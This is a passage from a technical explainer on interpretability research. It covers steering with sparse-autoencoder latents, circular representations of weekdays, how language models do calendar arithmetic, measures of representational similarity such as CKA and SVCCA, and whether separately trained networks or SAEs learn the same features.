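| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked when only the relation changed. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle these relations better than a fixed set of latents could, because the right answer depends so much on the verb.

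The intervention shows that the country components matter for facts about countries. They are also fairly specific, because ablating them left accuracy on verbs at 100% and reduced accuracy on translation only to 93%. The verb components were less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

It is less clear how much of the effect depends on using a group of latents. Steering with only the most influential latent for each country and relation still worked in 83% of cases for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both. Using the full components adds 10 to 15 percentage points. Deng and colleagues interpret this gain as evidence that concepts are spread over many features. The gain could also arise because latents in successive layers partly repeat each other. The residual stream carries information forward, so the SAEs of several layers may each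 find the same "China" direction, and removing it at all of those layers would work better than removing it at one.

The components span multiple layers rather than forming groups within one, since every edge joins latents in neighbouring layers. Eight of the ten country components start in the first layer, and the one for China runs through nearly the whole model, while the relation components for countries occupy only the last quarter to half of the model. The edges are correlations rather than weights or measured effects, so a component isn't a circuit in the standard sense either.

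### The circle of days

The circle of weekdays lies within one layer. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a study of features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other. If we know how far to the right a point is, only two heights are possible.

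An SAE with just two latents for a circle would usually need both to be active to describe a point on it. The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE learns many latents around the circle and uses one at a time. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for clusters of latents with similar directions, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a flat circle, neighbours have a similarity of cos(360°/7) = 0.62, while latents three steps apart have −0.90. With a cut-off of 0.5, each latent is linked only to its two neighbours, but these links are enough to join all seven into one cluster. Engels and colleagues then rebuilt the layer's activations from each cluster's latents alone and plotted the directions in which the rebuilt activations varied most.

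Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an automatic score for irreducibility. Few other clusters were interpretable, and the researchers don't know whether this is because such features are rare or because their method misses them.

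Like co-activation, a circle can come from the data alone. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite two recent papers that trace such shapes to regularities in the training data. We can see why by supposing that the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are. Let the inner product of their vectors be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. The strength of a pattern that goes around *k* times in a week is then

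λₖ = 1 + 2(0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7))

This gives 3.2 for *k* = 0, the part that all the days have in common, and 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20 for *k* = 1, 2 and 3. The strongest pattern after the common part is therefore *k* = 1, which goes around once and places the days in order on a circle. A model whose vectors only reflect how similarly the days occur in text would have this circle whether or not the model used it for anything.

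GPT-2 may be such a model, at least for arithmetic. On questions like "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, where guessing would get 7. On the equivalent questions about months it got 10 of 144, where guessing would get 12. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle. They number the days and fit a linear map from the activations at the day's token to the point

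(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

where *a* is the number of the day. If Monday is 0, its point is (1, 0), and Wednesday's is (−0.22, 0.97). To turn Monday into Wednesday, they moved the activations to Wednesday's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. This removed any other trace of the day at that token. In early layers, the change affected the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at the token with those from a Wednesday prompt. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

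For this test they had fitted the plane to the arithmetic prompts. They repeated the test in layer 8 of Mistral with the plane from the SAE cluster, which worked nearly as well. The new answer's score exceeded the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. So the model uses the group of features that they found by clustering.

### What the model does with the circle

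The points between Monday and Tuesday on a circle of weekdays could represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves Mistral's activations slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences that stop just before an hour, such as a train's departure time. Moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

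They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. Uncertainty between two days mostly moves the activations towards the centre along one day's "spoke", so it doesn't fill the gaps between the states either. The result may not extend to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

The intervention by Engels and colleagues shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it finds the answer by moving around it. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama 3.1 8B instead uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Feucht, Haklay and their co-authors copied part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the month question into an addition prompt, the model usually answered 14,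 or sometimes 114 for reasons they could only guess at. Since February could also be represented as 2, the answer 14 means the model must still have had the ordinary sum at this point. The circle seems to supply the input to a general addition mechanism.

That mechanism contains the 28 neurons mentioned earlier, all in the MLP of layer 18. The researchers used interventions to find the part of the residual stream that holds the sum, then selected these neurons because their output weights point towards it. The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Ablating the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

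The cluster with a period of 2 consists of two neurons, which separate odd sums from even ones. When the researchers ablated just these two, the model shifted probability from the correct answer to the numbers next to it, which have the opposite parity, as one would expect if it had lost the distinction between odd and even. In this case, the intervention confirms both that the group matters and what it does.

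## How can one tell whether two networks share a feature or a group of features?

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because a network's neurons come in an arbitrary order and its activation space can have arbitrary axes. To compare single features, they look at when the features are active. To compare groups, they also pair up features across the two networks, then compare relations within each group, such as the distances between features. The resulting score depends heavily on the pairing and the measure, so it means little until we know what unrelated features would score.

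### Arbitrary order and arbitrary axes

Neurons can swap places without changing what a network computes, so the first neuron in one network need not correspond to the first neuron in another. Likewise, latent 4,000 in one SAE dictionary may be unrelated to latent 4,000 in another, and it may have no counterpart there at all. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) call this the permutation issue in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

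They call the other obstacle the rotational issue. Suppose two networks both represent whether a text is about China, one along the direction (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0, although they represent the same property. As with the rotated residual stream, such differences don't have to affect a network's behaviour. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show this for any invertible matrix M, with X for a layer's activations and W for the weights that follow:

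(XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW

The factor M⁻¹ in the next layer's weights undoes the change of axes, although ReLU neurons allow fewer such changes. Reordering neurons is one such change, so any measure that ignores rotations and reflections also ignores the order of the neurons. Such a measure doesn't ignore the order of latents if the latents are what we want to compare.

### Matching features by when they are active

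The activations of a feature on a given text don't depend on its place in a list or on the network's axes. We can therefore run both networks on the same text and compute the correlation between a feature in one network and a feature in the other:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two features' activations at token *t*, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The networks have to split the text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compare only models that share a tokenizer.

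The method also needs a lot of text. For the language models Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens to match two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, which gives over a billion possible pairs. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about three times in this sample, so a few coincidences are enough for a high correlation. Lan and colleagues got similar overall results with 90,000 tokens, but the individual pairs could still be wrong.

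More text doesn't help when two different features respond to the same inputs, like the detectors for fur and for dog bodies. Lan and colleagues suspect that this happens often with punctuation, because a model can gather information about a whole sentence at its final exclamation mark. A feature for names and a feature for food could then both be active on exclamation marks. They therefore discarded features that had spaces, line breaks or common punctuation marks among the five tokens that activated them most strongly, and kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword. These filters and the removal of duplicate partners typically left 20% of the pairs, so the similarity scores describe only this selected part of the dictionaries.

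### One partner or several

Suppose the first network has features a₁ and a₂, the second has b₁ and b₂, and the correlations are as follows:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If we match every feature of the first network to its most correlated feature in the second, both a₁ and a₂ are matched to b₁. This is a many-to-one matching. For a one-to-one matching, we could accept the highest correlation first, which pairs a₁ with b₁ and leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, which here pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.6. This separates a₁ from its best match. The algorithm would also pair features that have no real counterpart, so its matches need a minimum similarity as well.

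A many-to-one match can be correct. One dictionary may have a latent for each day of the week where the other has a single latent for all seven. But matching all seven to one latent collapses them into a single point, so we can't compare how the days are arranged. Lan and colleagues suggest that such collapses add noise. When they compared layer 2 of Pythia-70m with layer 3 of Pythia-160m and kept only one-to-one pairs, the number of pairs fell from 7,788 to 3,152 and the similarity score rose from 0.03 to 0.35. Scores for most other layers changed far less, and a few fell slightly.

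### Matching features by their directions

If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, their decoder directions share the same axes, so we can compare them without running any text through the model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compute the absolute cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every one in the other, then match the directions with the Hungarian algorithm.

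They count a latent as "paired" if its best cosine with any latent in the other SAE is above 0.7. To count as "shared", it must have the same one-to-one partner whether the latents are matched by decoder or encoder directions, and both cosines must be above 0.7. For SAEs trained with different seeds on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents were paired in one set-up but only 1.7% were shared. A paper could report either number as "the share of features that recur", so such percentages are comparable only if they use the same criterion.

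The cosine of two decoder directions is meaningless when they come from different models, as the China example shows. Often we can't even calculate it because the directions have different numbers of components, such as 512 in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m. To compare them, we would first have to fit a map from one model's axes to the other's, like the rotation in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Matching features by cosine and by activation can give similar results where both methods apply. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on one small model and found a similarity score of 0.92 when matching by cosine and 0.94 when matching by activation.

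### Comparing how two networks arrange inputs

Most similarity measures compare how two layers arrange a set of inputs, without matching individual features. Let X be a table of the first layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the second layer. Both tables have each column's average subtracted. Both networks receive the same inputs, so row 17 of X and row 17 of Y describe the same input, and the comparison doesn't require knowing which columns correspond.

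Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this with distances. It comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, faced the problem of matching the units of a model to measurements of a brain. For each network, we calculate the distance between every two inputs,

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

and then correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank. According to *Representational geometry*, this removes the need to match individual units, which can be difficult and generally requires separate data.

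Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. The table XXᵀ contains the inner product of every two inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. If we treat each table as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine between the two lists. Kornblith and colleagues show that its linear version equals

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures of this kind.

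Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) looks for directions in the two layers that carry the same information. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, start by reducing each layer to the directions in which its activations vary most, usually enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. They then choose a direction in each layer so that the inputs' values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. The next two directions must again correlate as strongly as possible, but each must be uncorrelated with the earlier one in its own layer. This continues until the smaller layer runs out of directions, and the score is the average correlation:

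SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r

Some papers change the last step. For example, *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) transforms the correlations and sums them instead of averaging them, so its scores are on a different scale.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score only considers which inputs are close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the fraction that the two sets have in common,

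m(i) = |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

and average this over all inputs. S(i) and T(i) are the two sets of neighbours, whose order doesn't matter. Huh and colleagues chose this measure partly because CKA also depends on exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not be important.

### Which differences a measure ignores

| Measure | What it compares | Changes it ignores |
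|---|---|---|
| RSA (by rank) | Order of the distances | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | Inner products | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| SVCCA | Best-correlated directions | Any invertible linear map that leaves the same directions after the first step |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Sets of close neighbours | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, and any distortion that keeps every set the same |

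The measures can give different scores when one network stretches some directions more than others. Suppose one network places four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another makes the first coordinate ten times as large. Canonical correlation without the reduction step gives a perfect score of 1, while linear CKA gives 0.71. SVCCA with the usual 99% cut-off also gives 1, but it ignores the second network's unstretched coordinate. The stretched coordinate has 100/101 of that network's variance, slightly more than 99%, so SVCCA drops the other one and would give 1 even if the two networks' second coordinates had nothing in common.

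Raghu and colleagues consider ignoring linear maps an advantage, and the next layer could undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale, and that the directions with the most variance tend to be similar across networks, so a measure that ignores scale discards useful information. They also prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps fails when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With two neurons and two inputs, for example, a linear map can move the activations (1, 0) and (0, 3) to almost any other two points, so the measure can't distinguish between these arrangements.

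Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the measures could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights. CKA did this reliably, but canonical correlation did not. However, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA can underrate the similarity of two networks when features are duplicated. If the second network is a copy of the square with the first neuron included twice, CKA falls from 1 to 0.95, although the duplicate adds no information.

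### Comparing how two networks arrange features

A high score for the arrangement of inputs doesn't mean that two dictionaries contain the same features. If we compare a layer with itself, all these measures give a perfect score, but two SAEs trained on that layer can have quite different latents, as Jedryszek and Crook's counts for images suggest.

To compare the arrangement of features, Lan and colleagues apply SVCCA and RSA to the decoder directions. The rows of the table are now features instead of inputs, and we don't know in advance which rows correspond. Lan and colleagues therefore first match the features by activation and put the matched rows in the same order. SVCCA and RSA account for the different axes, but an error in the matching directly affects the score.

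Consider three features at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) in one network. Features 1 and 2 are 3 apart, features 1 and 3 are 5 apart, and features 2 and 3 are 4 apart. The other network has the same triangle rotated by 90 degrees, with features at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 3). The table shows the distances in the second network for different pairings, and their rank correlation with the distances 3, 5 and 4 in the first:

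| Pairing | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Labels 1 and 2 swapped | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Labels 2 and 3 swapped | 5 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The two triangles are identical throughout. With the wrong pairing, we might conclude that the networks arrange their features in opposite ways.

Even with the correct pairing, a score of 1 for three features is weak evidence that the networks are related. The three features can be paired in six ways, which give scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, so a random pairing has a one in six chance of scoring 1.

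### Comparing a score with chance

With more features, researchers can't try every pairing, so they shuffle one network's features many times and recalculate the score each time. The shuffled scores form a null distribution, which shows what to expect if the pairing is meaningless. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do the same with inputs, and calculate the p-value as

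p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 100 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The score that unrelated representations get by chance varies a great deal between measures. For mutual nearest neighbours, Gröger and colleagues prove that it averages *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.01. For linear CKA, the chance score also depends on the number of neurons. If two layers of 1,000 neurons contain only independent random noise, their CKA on 1,000 inputs is about 0.5, which is one reason large networks can look more similar than they are.

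The size of a group also affects the comparison. In a comparison of two Gemma models, Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA score of 0.39 for 21 features related to countries and 0.30 for 51 features related to nature. Shuffled pairings of the same features averaged 0.17 for countries and 0.11 for nature. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.01, so only the nature score, though lower, passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Canonical correlation alone would fail for these groups, because 21 features in a space of over 2,000 dimensions would nearly always get a perfect score, however we paired them. The result for a small group therefore depends on how many directions SVCCA keeps in its first step.

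Shuffling tests whether the pairing matters, but not whether a similarity is specific to a particular group. To test that, Lan and colleagues also compare each group with the same number of randomly chosen features.

A weak similarity can have a low p-value. For 228 features related to time in the two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.59 and the RSA score was 0.10, and both had p-values of about zero. There are 25,878 distances among 228 features, so even slight agreement between the two models' distances can be clearly better than chance. The SVCCA score may be higher than the RSA score because the two arrangements differ by unequal stretching, which SVCCA mostly ignores and RSA doesn't. Features can also match well individually without being arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only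 0.03.

### The same features can have different uses

All of these scores compare activations or directions within a layer and don't measure how the rest of the network uses them. The first layers of the distance network and its signed-difference version would therefore get a perfect score on every measure.

Raghu and colleagues trained two networks with different random starting weights to classify small photographs, then used their measure, SVCCA, to find the directions the networks had in common. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the top 25 of these directions, the network was nearly as accurate as before. The shared directions therefore matter for the network's answers, but the two networks may still compute different things from them.

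In model stitching, as Huh and colleagues describe it, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and test how well the combination performs. If it performs well, the second network can use the first one's features. But we can't tell from stitching how the first network uses its own features. For example, we could attach the first layer of the signed-difference network to neuron C of the distance network, and the combination would return correct distances. To learn how each network uses the matched features, we would have to change them in each network and compare the effects on the output, or compare the outgoing weights of those features.

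## Do different networks learn the same features?

Separately trained networks learn some of the same features, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many. Early studies compared neurons and found near-perfect counterparts for some but none for others. Comparing SAE latents is difficult because two SAEs trained on the same network can differ in more than half of their latents, so a missing match between two networks may not reflect any difference between the networks themselves. A detailed study of how language models represent numbers shows that the answer also depends on what counts as the same feature.

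### Neurons in image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier similar to AlexNet from different random weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. To find out whether they had also learned the same features, Li and colleagues ran them on the same photographs and correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another.

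In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations close to 1 and the worst-matched around 0.3. The other four convolutional layers also had both near-perfect matches and neurons without a counterpart. On average, the networks agreed most in the first layer and least in the fourth. Matching neurons by mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, gave similar results, with seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer staying the same.

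Some neurons had a good match in another network only if several neurons could share the same partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent the range of human faces while another uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent the same faces. They also found that small groups of neurons in different networks cover similar subspaces even when the individual neurons differ. A poor match could therefore mean either that a feature was missing or that several neurons shared it, and comparing single neurons couldn't show which. The comparison was also limited to four networks with the same architecture and training data.

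Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks, which shows that a feature can also recur across architectures. But researchers found these detectors by looking for a feature they already knew, so we can't use them to estimate what share of a network's features recurs. Curved edges are also common in photographs and useful for recognising many objects, so rarer features could easily be less consistent.

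### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random seed. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one version, they searched every layer of the other four for the neuron most correlated with it over 100 million tokens.

With so many candidates, some neurons will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer at random, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's axes. They then subtracted one result from the other:

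excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

A neuron's excess correlation is its average correlation with its best matches in the other four versions, minus the same average for its best matches among the mixed neurons. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.25, the excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons, slightly more than 1%, met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

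The universal neurons are active on few tokens, and most are easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to medical text, or to any token that follows a comma.

The models could still have more than 1% of their features in common. Suppose one model has a separate neuron for each of four unrelated features that vary equally, and another represents the same features with four neurons that each respond to an equal mixture of all four. The correlation between a neuron in the first model and any neuron in the second is then at most 1/√4 = 0.5. Once we subtract the chance level, none of these neurons counts as universal, although the models have identical features. Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentage as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most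 of a network's behaviour.

The percentage also depends on the cut-off, and there is no principled way to choose one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for five versions of GPT-2 small at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next.

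Nandan and colleagues also found that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, but setting all the other neurons to zero changed them very little. This is surprising because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, and a replication would be useful. Universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect, so the result may be weaker evidence about the later layers.

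Networks can also be similar in how many neurons do a certain kind of job, even if no particular neuron has a counterpart in another network. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that make a related set of tokens more likely, such as the numbers of years. These neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model until close to the end, where neurons that make such sets *less* likely abruptly become more common than them.

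### Two dictionaries for one network

SAEs should improve on neurons because they are designed to separate mixed features. But if a latent from one model has no counterpart in another, either the second model lacks the feature or its SAE didn't find it. We can test the second possibility by training two SAEs on the same model. Both receive identical activations, so any disagreement must come from the SAEs.

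In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared top-*k* SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, differing only in their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched. SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160m shared 42% of them, while SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs on the Pythia MLP matched more latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight.

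Latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10.

If two networks had exactly the same features and we compared them using SAEs like those for Llama, we should still expect only around 30% of the latents to match. A 30% match rate would therefore be no evidence that the networks differ.

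The limit depends on how the SAEs are set up. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs overlapped less when they had larger dictionaries or more latents active at a time, and more when they were trained longer. SAEs with the older ReLU design also overlapped more with each other than top-*k* SAEs did.

Jedryszek and Crook increased the overlap between SAEs by adding a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Across three seeds, SAEs for Pythia-70m shared less than 2% of their latents without the penalty and about 35% of the latents still in use with it. In one set-up, the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents in use, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. The language model was the same throughout, so the low overlap without the penalty can't have come from the model.

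### Which latents fail to recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the latents that don't recur. They trained 96 top-*k* SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated the probability of finding it again:

p = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

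They called a latent stable if it appeared in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs (*p* ≥ 0.95) and unstable if it appeared in at most four (*p* ≤ 0.05). About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and *p* averaged around 0.75. This average is much higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but these dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's copy of the activations, then ran the rest of GPT-2 on what remained. Removing stable latents damaged the copy and the next-token predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. The two groups also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions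 contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

A control experiment makes these results more convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but latents could still score highly on the automatic test of interpretability. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a latent reflects something the network learned.

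### How a subspace can recur without its directions

Unstable latents aren't just noise, however. They can be different ways of dividing up the same part of the activation space. The layer with two neurons that represents colours is a simple example. Suppose two SAEs with different seeds learn these directions:

| First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|
| red (1, 0) | yellow (0.5, 0.87) |
| green (−0.5, 0.87) | cyan (−1, 0) |
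| blue (−0.5, −0.87) | magenta (0.5, −0.87) |

Yellow has a cosine of 0.5 with red, 0.5 with green and −1 with blue. The same is true of cyan and magenta with their own neighbours and opposites, so no latent reaches the usual cut-off of 0.7 and the two SAEs share no latents by this measure. But each SAE can represent any point in the plane. Orange, at (0.87, 0.5), is 1.15 × red + 0.58 × green in the first SAE and 1.15 × yellow + 0.58 × magenta in the second. Both descriptions are exact, use two latents and have the same total strength. If all hues are equally common, neither SAE is better, and which one we get depends on the random seed.

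If instead every input to the layer is pure red, green or blue, the first SAE describes each one with a single latent of strength 1. The second uses yellow and magenta at full strength to make red, which doubles the sparsity penalty. Training should therefore favour red, green and blue for any seed. This makes individual directions more reproducible when the inputs are concentrated on them than when the inputs fill the space between them.

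Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions along which one SAE's unstable latents vary accounted for nearly as much of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents. These subspaces are large, though. The unstable latents occupy hundreds of dimensions, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial data set with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 with nearly every seed. Latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the 20 features there were just as real as the others. An unstable latent can therefore be a sign of definite features nearby that the SAE failed to separate. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a language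 model has this cause.

This suggests that researchers comparing networks should match groups of latents, or the subspaces they cover, before concluding that a feature is missing. Barez and colleagues similarly note that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than single features.

### Why larger dictionaries agree less

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of the disagreement between SAEs is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They assume that a network's activations are sums of a few atoms at a time, and prove that an SAE which is close to the best possible for its size recovers the most common ones. An SAE with *m* latents is guaranteed to recover atom *i* if

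pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. The constant C depends on how exact the recovery has to be. Suppose there are five atoms with shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, and C is 2. For an SAE with three latents, T(3) is 0.1, so the guarantee covers only the two atoms with shares of at least 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The third latent might mix several of the rarer atoms, and which ones could depend on the seed.

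If the shares fall with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the size of the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms in the guarantee. The guaranteed *share* of the dictionary is then cut in half. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs usually do much better than this, but measurements on real SAEs go in the same direction. They trained SAEs with different seeds on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers:

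| Latents in the SAE | Matched across seeds | Number matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | about 470 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | about 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | about 17,860 |

As SAEs get larger, the percentage of latents that match falls, but the number that match rises nearly fortyfold from the smallest SAE to the largest. Larger dictionaries find more features that are reproducible, and even more latents that depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the falling percentage that SAEs diverge as they grow, but the percentage is a poor measure of how much two dictionaries have in common. The fall is discouraging for someone who wants a complete and unique list of a network's features.

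The latents that reappear across seeds also tend to reappear when the SAE's size or training text changes. About 73% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in every larger SAE, up to the one with 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

Peng and colleagues also compared two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, by matching latents by activation in SAEs with 131,072 latents each. About 11,000 latents (8% of each SAE) had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for trade tariffs and for comments in source code. With a cut-off of 0.5, there were 27,000 (21%). The unmatched latents aren't necessarily features that only one model has, because two SAEs of this size probably wouldn't agree on most of their latents even for the same model. The results may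 also not carry over to the layers inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a natural next test.

### How language models represent numbers

We can avoid the problem of matching latents by choosing a property in advance and checking how each network represents it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did this for the numbers from 0 to 999. They looked at the numbers' embeddings, which are the lists of activations that a language model starts from before its first layer. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number *n*. To look for patterns that repeat every *T* numbers, Fu and colleagues calculate

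F(1/T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πin/T)

where *N* is 1,000 and the sum runs over all the numbers. If the embeddings of even numbers differ systematically from those of odd numbers, F(1/2) is large.

Every language model examined had clear spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the much simpler word embeddings GloVe and FastText. This appears to be a very strong case of convergence.

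However, the same spikes appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers like 20 and 50 more often than 17 or 53. The *Convergent Evolution* project page therefore warns that a spike is evidence about the training text and not necessarily about the model.

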